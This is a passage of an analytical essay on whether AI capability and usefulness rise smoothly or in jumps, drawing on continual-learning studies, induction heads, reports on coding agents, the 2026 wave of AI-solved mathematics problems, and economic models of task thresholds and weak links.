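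These scores look low partly because failures compound across levels. If an agent had a constant 75% chance of passing each level, it would finish about 24% of the five-level tasks and pass 46% of all the levels, close to the actual results. So the scores alone don't show whether the agent failed to learn or just found the assignments difficult. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses this problem with six subjects that contain hidden patterns an agent can't know in advance, so its performance should improve only if it uses its earlier experience.

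In November, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, most with a 30-minute limit. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation history from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they scored an average of 24 points higher with it than without it, on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five still scored higher with their history. The two most capable starting models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, finished slightly worse on average with their history than without it. Most comparisons used only one pair of runs, so small differences at the deadline could easily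 be due to chance.

The results fit a partial version of continual learning. Experience saved the agents time but didn't reliably improve their final work. Qin and colleagues also compared agents given relevant lessons, lessons from the wrong problems, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed how agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result. The researchers conclude that keeping knowledge and using it well are separate abilities, so continual learning may have several parts that improve at different times.

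### Would solving it unlock everything at once?

Patel expects people to see a flawed early form of continual learning well before one that matches humans, because developers have an incentive to release improvements quickly. A commenter on his essay who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes a similar path. Developers might at first retrain a model every week on data from its work, then every day, and only later find a more elegant method.

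This corresponds to the case in the 100-task example where tasks need different amounts of S, which produces a ramp. Its steepness depends on whether people can use the early versions. For example, a design assistant that remembers half of a client's preferences is still somewhat useful, but a medical assistant that remembers only half of a patient's allergies may be useless.

Workarounds also make the jump smaller. A company can write better notes, give a model access to old messages or train it on examples of the company's work. Suppose such methods let AI do half of the 60 tasks without S. The total would then go from 49 to 70 when S arrives at level 70, a jump of 21 tasks instead of 42. Developers might also collect enough data to train AI for each job separately. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for this data, which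 some people expect to take years or decades to collect, would probably slow rapid progress without stopping it.

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, objected that other weaknesses were holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents could not match what a human programmer does in three hours, and Greenblatt blamed poor judgement and general confusion more than a failure to learn on the job. That comparison is now out of date, but gaining one ability still isn't enough for tasks whose other requirements the system doesn't meet. In the example, this keeps 18 of the 60 tasks that need S out of reach after S arrives at level 70.

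This objection weakens as models improve at everything except continual learning, because it becomes the only missing capability for more tasks. Solving it later would therefore cause a larger jump. The MIT survey can't show how many tasks already lack only continual learning, because its written task descriptions supplied much of the background that a worker would normally have to learn.

Greenblatt also doubts that human learning is fundamentally different from the methods developers already use. Reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts a model according to how well its attempts work. AI is worse than people at judging its own results and needs more examples to learn the same thing, but both weaknesses can shrink gradually. If they do, continual learning will improve gradually too.

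Skill S in the example only removed an obstacle, but a system that became good at continual learning would also improve at its other skills and so pass more thresholds. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime. A training run with 10^26 calculations uses over 300 times as many, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could go far beyond human ability almost at once. The jump would be slower if efficient learning took much more computing power for each example. Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research before it can learn as efficiently as the best humans, by using more data and computing power to make up for its less efficient learning.

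## Have many abilities arrived together in practice?

There is a clear example in how language models use the earlier part of a text. Most language models contain *attention heads*, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a kind of head that finds the last place the current word appeared and predicts that the word that followed it there will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" once, this *induction head* helps the model guess "Okafor" when it next reads "Captain", even if the name never appeared in its training text.

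Olsson and colleagues followed 34 networks through training. In those with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short period early on, and the networks became much better at using earlier text during the same period. This change left a visible bump in the total loss. When the researchers altered small networks so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came sooner, and disabling the heads in small networks removed most of the improvement. The evidence for large networks was mainly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

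If the quantization model is right, jumps this visible should be rare because no single skill accounts for much of the loss. Induction heads are an exception because almost all text repeats itself. But their jump occurs before the model can do much that is useful, and the loss curve is smooth again afterwards. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) later found that larger models rely mainly on a different kind of head to learn a task from examples, although many of those heads start out as induction heads.

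*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores rose gradually as loss fell. On the other four, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Those four benchmarks have a lot in common, though. Two are multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two contain the same school arithmetic problems in those two languages. The exams may also share a bottleneck that has little to do with knowledge. Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES* that weak models struggle with lettered options and do better when testers score them on the text of each answer. Also, improvement only began at a loss of 2.2, and language models took years to get from there to high scores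 on MMLU, the English exam.

### Did coding agents cross a line in late 2025?

Many programmers reported a sudden change in the winter of 2025–26. Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, wrote in January 2026 that the models released around November had improved incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that many much harder coding problems became solvable at once. Users would see almost exactly this if the thresholds for many tasks were clustered together.

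Willison collected similar accounts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some exceptions. Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, described finishing side projects that had waited a decade, and a data conversion he would once have charged $350,000 for. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, tried to find the new models' limits by giving them tasks that would have taken him months, and they kept succeeding.

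These reports are useful because experienced programmers were using the systems for real work, and some of them had expected to be disappointed. But the reports are weak evidence about thresholds, because none of the programmers gave the old and new models the same tasks and counted the failures. People who hear that agents have improved also attempt harder tasks, so part of the change may be in what they tried. The writers also read one another, so their reports aren't independent, and they disagree by about a month on when the change happened.

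The step was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the standard benchmark, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. OpenAI's new coding model scored 77.9% in mid-November, 0.7 percentage points above the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Both observations could be right, because users apply their own threshold. Suppose someone hands over a job only if the agent will succeed at least two times in three. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 0.69% of steps finishes half of its 100-step jobs, so this person does them by hand. If a new model halves the error rate, the success rate rises by 21 points to 71%, which is enough for the person to switch from doing all of these jobs by hand to handing them all over.

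The limit on how much text a model can read at a time may also have been a shared bottleneck, since long coding sessions used to exceed it. OpenAI trained its November model to summarise its session and continue from the summary, which would help with any task too long to fit. But Willison noted that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already did a version of this, so summarising can't explain the whole change.

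### How sudden was the wave of mathematical results?

The mathematics of 2026 is a better test, because problems stay the same from year to year and other people can check proofs. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Ten more advances followed on 1 August, and results on 372 problems on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

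Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave by ranking open problems according to how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, by AI or by people relying heavily on it. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. The speed-up was large at every level of fame:

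| Rank by number of mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The old rate of about 1% a year roughly agrees with an earlier estimate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, which means about 0.7% of them are resolved each year.

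The new rate gives a rough estimate of the threshold spread. If the thresholds of the top 100 problems follow a bell curve, and AI could solve 1% of the problems in May and 32% by late November, then capability moved 1.9 standard deviations in half a year. One standard deviation is therefore about three months of progress, compared with 4.4 years for the office tasks in the MIT survey. If the pace continued, AI would go from solving 10% of these problems to solving 90% in about eight months.

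The three months equal the spread of the thresholds divided by the speed at which capability rose. That time could be short because the thresholds in mathematics lie close together or because mathematical ability was rising very fast. The calculation also holds only if problems stayed open in May because AI wasn't good enough to solve them, but nobody had yet tried most of them with the best models.

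A list of open problems also makes progress look sudden because it contains only problems that mathematicians haven't managed to solve. An AI that improved steadily from the level of a schoolchild to that of a good professor would score close to zero the whole time. Its score would start to rise only when it outdid the people who had already tried the problems.

Results on easier problems show this earlier progress. In mid-2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. First Proof (2026) tests AI on research problems that have known solutions of at most 12 pages. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems right in June 2026, when AI had solved very few famous open problems. In October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems.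 The gain of two or three problems could partly be luck, since each test had only ten. Over the same four months, the number of famous problems solved by AI rose from almost none to dozens.

Even the Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the primes all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. For more than a century, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin sliver at the edges. One of OpenAI's October papers excluded them from a quarter of the strip, and another company produced the full proof about six weeks later. A count of solved problems would include the full proof but not the earlier partial result.

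### Did more computation or more attempts cause the wave?

At least four things could have produced so many results in so short a time. A skill that most problems need may have become good enough. Capability may have risen quickly past thresholds that were still far apart. Companies may have tried many problems at once and published the results together, or used far more computation on each problem.

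Computation is the easiest to check, and most of the results didn't use much of it. Binder estimates that nine problems with usable data cost about $110 each on average. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI as putting the total cost of finding its ten August solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result used about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Companies could easily have spent that much per problem a year earlier.

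A few famous results were exceptions. Binder estimates that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, cost around $2.7 million, about 25,000 times the average. OpenAI has said that the October result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure.

Extra computation helps, but it seems to help much less than a better model does. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, over 50 times as much. Each solved two more problems than it had in June, at a lower cost.

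The number of attempts is harder to judge, because companies usually announce successes and keep quiet about failures. The mathematician Terence Tao complained about this in a 2026 lecture. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. They therefore chose the problems before any model attempted them. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by Erdős, selected 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and interesting. The research group Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

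Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. That difference is unlikely to be chance, because Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. If the older models had been nearly as reliable on those problems, at least one of them would almost certainly have succeeded.

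The older models failed in all 272 of their attempts. So this set had no large backlog of problems that earlier models could have solved if someone had asked, at least with this budget and the requirement to write the proof in Lean. Writing in Lean can add a lot of work. The May disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the disproof relied on.

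For more obscure problems, the number of attempts probably matters more. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the wave, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that a busy researcher may never spend the few days needed to try the obvious ideas on a question of minor interest. A cheap model can try them on every question in a catalogue. Some of these problems may have needed only time, and no more skill than many mathematicians have. But neglect is a poor explanation for why five of the ten most discussed problems in mathematics were solved in the same six months.

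Publishing many results together accounts for the spike on 6 October, but it doesn't affect a count over half a year.

### What about the nine problems in ten that AI didn't solve?

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its unreleased model and published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions therefore cover about 6% of the problems posed. OpenAI withdrew three proofs soon after the release, which barely changes these figures.

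If most of the problems had gone unsolved mainly because one skill was missing, most of them should have been solved once that skill arrived, but at most one in eleven were. Either few problems were unsolved only because that skill was missing, or no single skill was responsible.

The unsolved problems could also be nearly within reach, since most attempts were short and a second might succeed. The repeated attempts on the Erdős problems are informative here. Besides the benchmark run, Epoch AI let Astra try again with larger budgets and different software, and spent over $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. The results for the five problems it solved at least once were:

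| Problem number in Bloom's catalogue | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed in all 172 of its attempts on the rest. If its chance of success on those had averaged even 2% per attempt, it would have had about a 97% chance of solving at least one. So at these budgets, two problems were well within Astra's ability, three were near the limit of its ability, and most were far beyond it. If the thresholds had all been close together, many more problems would have been near that limit.

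Other systems soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of a set of hard problems, solved within about two months of Bloom choosing them. The other 51 remained unsolved, including many that the stronger model had presumably also tried.

I would expect this pattern if capability rose quickly past thresholds that were still well spread out.

 

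A shared skill may still have helped to start the rise. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, including number theory, where Litt had found models weak compared with fields like optimisation. He thought the main obstacle there, as everywhere else, was that models couldn't sustain work that takes a person months. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result used between 1 and 20 million tokens, as much text as in seven to 150 novels. The ability to keep an argument coherent for that long is useful in every branch of mathematics.

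Models also seem good at applying techniques from one branch of mathematics to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that used it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be. The May disproof had also drawn on a distant branch of mathematics, and within days people used related techniques to solve other important problems.

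Some of the results also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a method for deciding whether any given equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such method exists. OpenAI's model extended this to fractions, using two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the one on the Riemann hypothesis. Solving one problem can therefore make others solvable, as in the percolation theory, so the 372 results are not all independent.

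### Can one field jump while AI as a whole improves smoothly?

Task thresholds can be bunched within each field but spread widely across fields. Suppose there are ten equally valuable fields. The thresholds within each have a standard deviation of three months of progress, as in the estimate for mathematics, and the fields' midpoints have a standard deviation of three years. The standard deviation across all tasks is then √(3² + 0.25²), or just over three years. AI would go from doing 10% of the tasks in a single field to doing 90% in about eight months, while the same rise across all fields would take most of a decade.

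With only ten fields, though, the total would climb in uneven steps. Each field would add about eight percentage points during its eight-month rise, and two fields that rose together would add 16. If the midpoints had a standard deviation of only six months, AI would go from doing 10% of all tasks to doing 90% in about 17 months. The pace of overall progress therefore depends more on how spread out the fields' rises are than on how sudden any one of them is.

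*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares several fields, mostly with data up to August. Reports of security flaws in software rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, though this was before the October release. But none of seven measures of algorithmic progress clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual rate.

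All three kinds of discovery are fairly easy to check, so ease of checking can't be the only reason some fields moved first. The page suggests that people may have spent more on AI in some fields, that some fields may suit AI better or have better data, or that companies may keep algorithmic improvements secret. Secrecy is a serious possibility because AI companies have good reason to hide a faster way to train models. Setting secrecy aside, the comparison suggests that a general surge in capability did not advance every field at the same time.

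Abilities that belong to the same job haven't all arrived together either. In First Proof's October test, GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten solutions right, but expert reviewers thought only four of the ten cited earlier work adequately. ProofCouncil got nine right, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for clarity. A mathematician may therefore still have to do a lot of work on a correct proof before publishing it.

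## Does the share of tasks done measure usefulness?

A correct proof with poor citations is still valuable because a mathematician can fix the citations, but a parachute with nine good seams and one bad one is worthless. The argument for smooth progress depends on most work being like the proof, so that usefulness is roughly a sum over tasks. If work is more like the parachute, AI could master tasks steadily for years without becoming very useful, and then become much more useful quickly.

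### How many whole jobs can AI do alone?

In a job of ten tasks with independent thresholds, AI's success at one task doesn't make success at the others any more or less likely. If AI can do a share p of all tasks, the probability that it can do all ten tasks in the job is p^10.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Share of ten-task jobs AI can do alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
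| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the share of tasks done rises by 15 percentage points, from 80% to 95%, the share of jobs done rises by 49 points. AI can't do a job until it can do the job's hardest task, just as it can't do a task until it has the last of the skills that task needs.

The share of jobs AI can do rises later and faster than the share of tasks, but it doesn't jump. If task thresholds have a spread of two units and capability rises by one unit a year, AI takes 5.1 years to go from doing 10% of tasks to doing 90%. If each job requires ten tasks, AI can't do 10% of jobs until it can do 79% of tasks, but it then takes only about three years to reach 90% of jobs.

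The assumption of independence probably makes the rise in the example too steep. Employers tend to group similar tasks into one job, so an AI that can do one of a translator's tasks can probably do several. If all ten tasks in each job had the same threshold, the share of jobs AI can do would equal the share of tasks it can do. Jobs also vary in how many tasks they include. With independent thresholds, an AI that can do 80% of tasks can do 33% of five-task jobs but only 1% of twenty-task jobs, so the variation spreads the rise over a longer period.

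Researchers who score occupations by how much AI could automate have to decide which parts of the work count as useful on their own. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores each task by its least automatable step. If a task has four easy writing steps and one step that AI cannot legally or physically perform, averaging the steps gives 80%, but this method gives zero. The method then adds up the task scores in each occupation, weighted by importance. It therefore assumes that the steps in a task are useful only together, while each task is useful on its own.

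### What if people do the rest?

AI can be useful in a job long before it can do all of it, because people can do the remaining tasks. In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds, so people should expect some strange ones in the history of AI. Ngo replied that there shouldn't be many in AI's impact, because "humans will be filling in the gaps of whatever AIs can't do". He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for our ancestors because nobody could fill the gaps for them, and that they would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

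Yudkowsky partly agreed, but drew a different conclusion. He expected early AI to be used in products that need one thing people can't do or do badly, while people kept doing everything else. He thought businesses would take the profits from these modest improvements and stop there. He therefore expected little effect on economic output until AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely.

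A simple formula gives some support to both of them. If AI does a share f of the work in no time at all, people still have to do the remaining 1 − f, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The table applies the law to tasks that all take a person the same amount of time. The last column again assumes a threshold spread of two units and progress of one unit a year.

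| AI's share of the work | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time | Speed-up if AI takes a tenth as long as a person | Years since AI could do half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times | 0 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.6 |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 6.2 |

AI takes 4.7 years to go from doing 1% of the work to doing half of it, and people end up working twice as fast. Over the next 4.7 years, the speed-up grows another fiftyfold. Progress is smooth throughout, and the spread of thresholds stays equally wide. The speed-up rises steeply at the end because so little human work remains that removing a bit more eliminates a large fraction of it.

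Whether each additional task AI does adds the same value depends on what people want from AI. In a 100-hour project, each extra percentage point of work that AI takes over saves a person one hour, whether AI's share goes from 10% to 11% or from 98% to 99%. Someone who wants to finish a fixed amount of work with less effort gains equally from both steps. But someone who wants to get as much done as possible increases their output by about 1% with the first step and doubles it with the second.

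The steep end of the curve also depends on AI doing its share in almost no time. If AI takes a tenth as long as a person, the speed-up can't exceed ten, and it is already above nine when AI does 99% of the work. Checking also limits the speed-up. If a person takes 5% as long to check AI's work as to do the work themselves, the speed-up can't exceed 20, even if AI does everything.

To fill AI's gaps, people also need a way to divide the work with it. A lawyer can have AI review documents and then plan the strategy herself. But as AI Impacts pointed out, a driver can't use a computer's fast reactions while still steering. In work like that, AI may add little until it can take over completely.

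### What if one weak task spoils the rest?

The speed-up formula measures time and assumes that AI does its share well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, examines what happens when how well people do each task matters. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in cold weather.

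In Kremer's model, each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product. For a given amount of equipment and number of workers, expected output is proportional to

q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

The key assumption is that quantity can't replace quality. A restaurant can't make up for the lack of a good chef by hiring two mediocre ones. If all ten tasks have a quality of 0.8, the product is worth 11% of its full value, and at 0.95 it is worth 60%. These percentages are the same as in the ten-task job, but here every task improves gradually instead of flipping.

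Multiplication also makes each improvement worth more when the other tasks are done well. Suppose AI raises the quality of one task from 0.5 to 0.99. This adds less than 7% of the product's full value if the other nine tasks each have a quality of 0.8, but 45% if they are each at 0.99.

Kremer wanted to explain why small differences in skill could lead to large differences in income between countries, and his model contains no forecast about AI. Applied to an AI that does every task itself and improves steadily, the model predicts a delay followed by a surge.

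People can avoid some of the delay by choosing where to use AI. Kremer also considers work done in stages, where workers can discard a faulty item before more effort goes into it. The most skilled workers then take the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most value. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the result was good enough. By the same logic, a firm with unreliable AI would use it for early drafts and have an experienced person finish the work.

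In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In a made-up example, a worker divides the day equally among ten tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the other nine each get 11% more time, which raises the product of their qualities 2.6-fold. The machine is then worth using even if it does its task only 40% as well as the worker did. Extra time surely helps less than this in most real jobs, but the example shows how even mediocre AI can be valuable early on.

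Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar point in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses. But Gans says the outcome also depends on demand. If clients don't want more legal advice when it becomes better and cheaper, lawyers who hand over 90% of their work to AI will have less to do, and firms will need fewer of them.

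Gans and Goldfarb's key assumption is that task qualities multiply while the worker's time stays fixed. Their model predicts uneven adoption more than a single late surge, because automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. The firm may therefore wait and then adopt several tools together, even if the tools improve smoothly.

### Can smoother AI still reorganise work suddenly?

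A firm's use of AI can change abruptly without an abrupt change in its costs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. AI can do several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a person checks only the final result. If it is wrong, AI repeats the whole chain. A longer chain reduces checking but is more likely to fail.

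The order of the steps can therefore matter as much as their difficulty. In one example, a person needs eight minutes for each of two easy steps and six minutes for each of two hard ones. AI succeeds at an easy step 70% of the time, and each attempt takes six minutes to request and check. Using AI for one easy step takes 8.6 minutes on average, so the firm doesn't bother. But if the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both before anybody checks, which takes 12.2 minutes instead of 16. With the same four steps in one order the firm uses no AI, while in the other it gives AI half of them. (The model leaves the unit of time open; minutes are for illustration.)

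As AI improves, a firm sometimes reaches what Demirer and colleagues call a *reorganization threshold*, where a different division of work becomes cheapest. In their two-step example, a person needs 14 minutes to do everything by hand. AI becomes worth using for the easy step once it succeeds half the time, but the total time has fallen only to 10.3 minutes when its success rate on that step reaches 92%. It then becomes worth letting AI do both steps, and the total time falls to four minutes as AI becomes perfect.

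The number of steps that AI does jumps at the threshold, but the cost doesn't, because the firm switches when the old and new arrangements cost the same. The benefit of further improvement does jump, becoming nearly 30 times as large in this example. The key assumption is that one check can cover several steps, which can produce both a delay and a steep gain afterwards. Across the economy, these steep gains may average out, because workflows differ and firms will reach their thresholds at different times.

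Demirer and colleagues also looked for signs of chaining in data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and people are more likely to use AI for a given kind of step if they also use it for the neighbouring ones. In jobs where the AI-suitable steps are more scattered, people give less of the work to AI, even when the share of suitable steps is the same. These patterns support the idea that tasks depend on their neighbours. But the data cover different workflows and don't follow firms over time, so they can't show whether firms reorganise suddenly as AI improves.

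### How much could weak links hold back the economy?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They call tasks *weak links* if output depends heavily on whichever tasks are scarcest. Their key assumption is the value of the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. They set σ to 0.3. Whenever σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of some tasks can't produce infinite output.

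They first consider an extreme case in which machines do some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and this matches the speed-up formula. When σ = 0.3, the gain is much smaller. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and at this σ, producing it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all the thinking work that people could do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20%. If σ were 0.75, automating that work would more than triple output.

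These small gains also depend on displaced workers not moving into the remaining tasks. If they do, the gains are far larger. The next table compares the two cases for a simplified economy in which people at first do every task equally well. It uses a special case that Jones and Tonetti work out in an appendix.

| Share of tasks done with infinite productivity | Output if displaced workers don't move (σ = 0.3) | Output if they move to the remaining tasks (σ = 0.3) |
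|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

In both cases the gain speeds up towards the end, but the size of the earlier gain depends on whether displaced workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse. Retraining takes years, so the economy could start close to the middle column and move gradually towards the last one.

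Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation might proceed, allowing new ideas to speed up further automation. In one simulation, machines improve as they have in the past across American business. Growth rises only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. (Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out physical limits, but it does indicate an extreme acceleration.)

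The model therefore predicts a delay, followed by a surge if automation eventually reaches every weak link. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without these permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years, so a forecaster with decades of accurate growth figures might still not know whether a surge was coming.

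Some historical evidence supports weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. But this conclusion is partly built into the assumptions, since the estimate falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises above 100% if σ is 0.5. The estimate also relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines had taken over by each date, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

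Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that sufficiently general AI would leave fewer weak links, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is about how widely the task thresholds are spread. Weak links will cause only a short delay if AI masters the last few tasks soon after the rest, but the delay could be long if a few essential tasks have thresholds far above the others, even when the share of tasks done is close to 100%.

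### Do valuable thresholds attract enough effort to cancel the jump?

Value can also jump because of the outside world, even if no task depends on another. AI Impacts calls this a *payoff threshold* and gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island.

The group replies that people put more effort into a goal when reaching it would be very valuable. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, makers whose guns fired at 100 metres per second would be willing to keep working on a faster one until it cost almost a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeeded, bullet speed would jump, but value for money would rise only a little, because the much better gun would also have a much higher price.

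AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and supports it with one case, nuclear weapons, which brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

The group's later historical study, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), provides a better test. It reports that ten events across 37 technological trends each produced more than a century's worth of progress at once, which is more large jumps than the group had verified by 2018. The researchers were looking for jumps, so this count may overstate how common jumps are.

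One of the ten closely resembles the boat example. Aircraft had been improving for years before one could cross the Atlantic non-stop. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts the first non-stop flight as a jump of more than 100 years in the speed of crossing. For military cargo, AI Impacts (2015) puts the jump at 351 years. The plane averaged 106 knots, compared with 18.6 for the record-setting steamship of 1884. But the plane was a converted wartime bomber, so the jump in what ordinary travellers could buy was much smaller.

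The Atlantic telegraph is a harder case for the reply, because many people wanted faster messages. Before 1858, ships carried all communication between Europe and North America. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the first cable as a jump of 2,085 years and the second, in 1866, as a jump of 1,335 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the capacity of communication links, measured as the amount of data times the distance. The technology improved fairly smoothly, but message speed jumped when a cable first crossed the ocean.

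The first cable's speed was much more impressive than its value. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) describes how Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send. An engineer then raised the voltage and destroyed the insulation after 400 messages, and a working link took another eight years. Even then, according to a blog post by the web-monitoring company Pingdom, a message cost about $100 at first, so the main customers were governments and large companies. The high price is what we would expect if the reply is right, although a blog post about prices is weak evidence of how much customers gained overall.

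The reply works less well when most of the cost comes before the first sale. In the gun example, each fast gun is expensive to make. But developers pay to train an AI model once and can then run many copies fairly cheaply. Competition can push the price towards the cost of running the model, so users may receive most of the jump in value. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, since most cost little to produce once the model was built.

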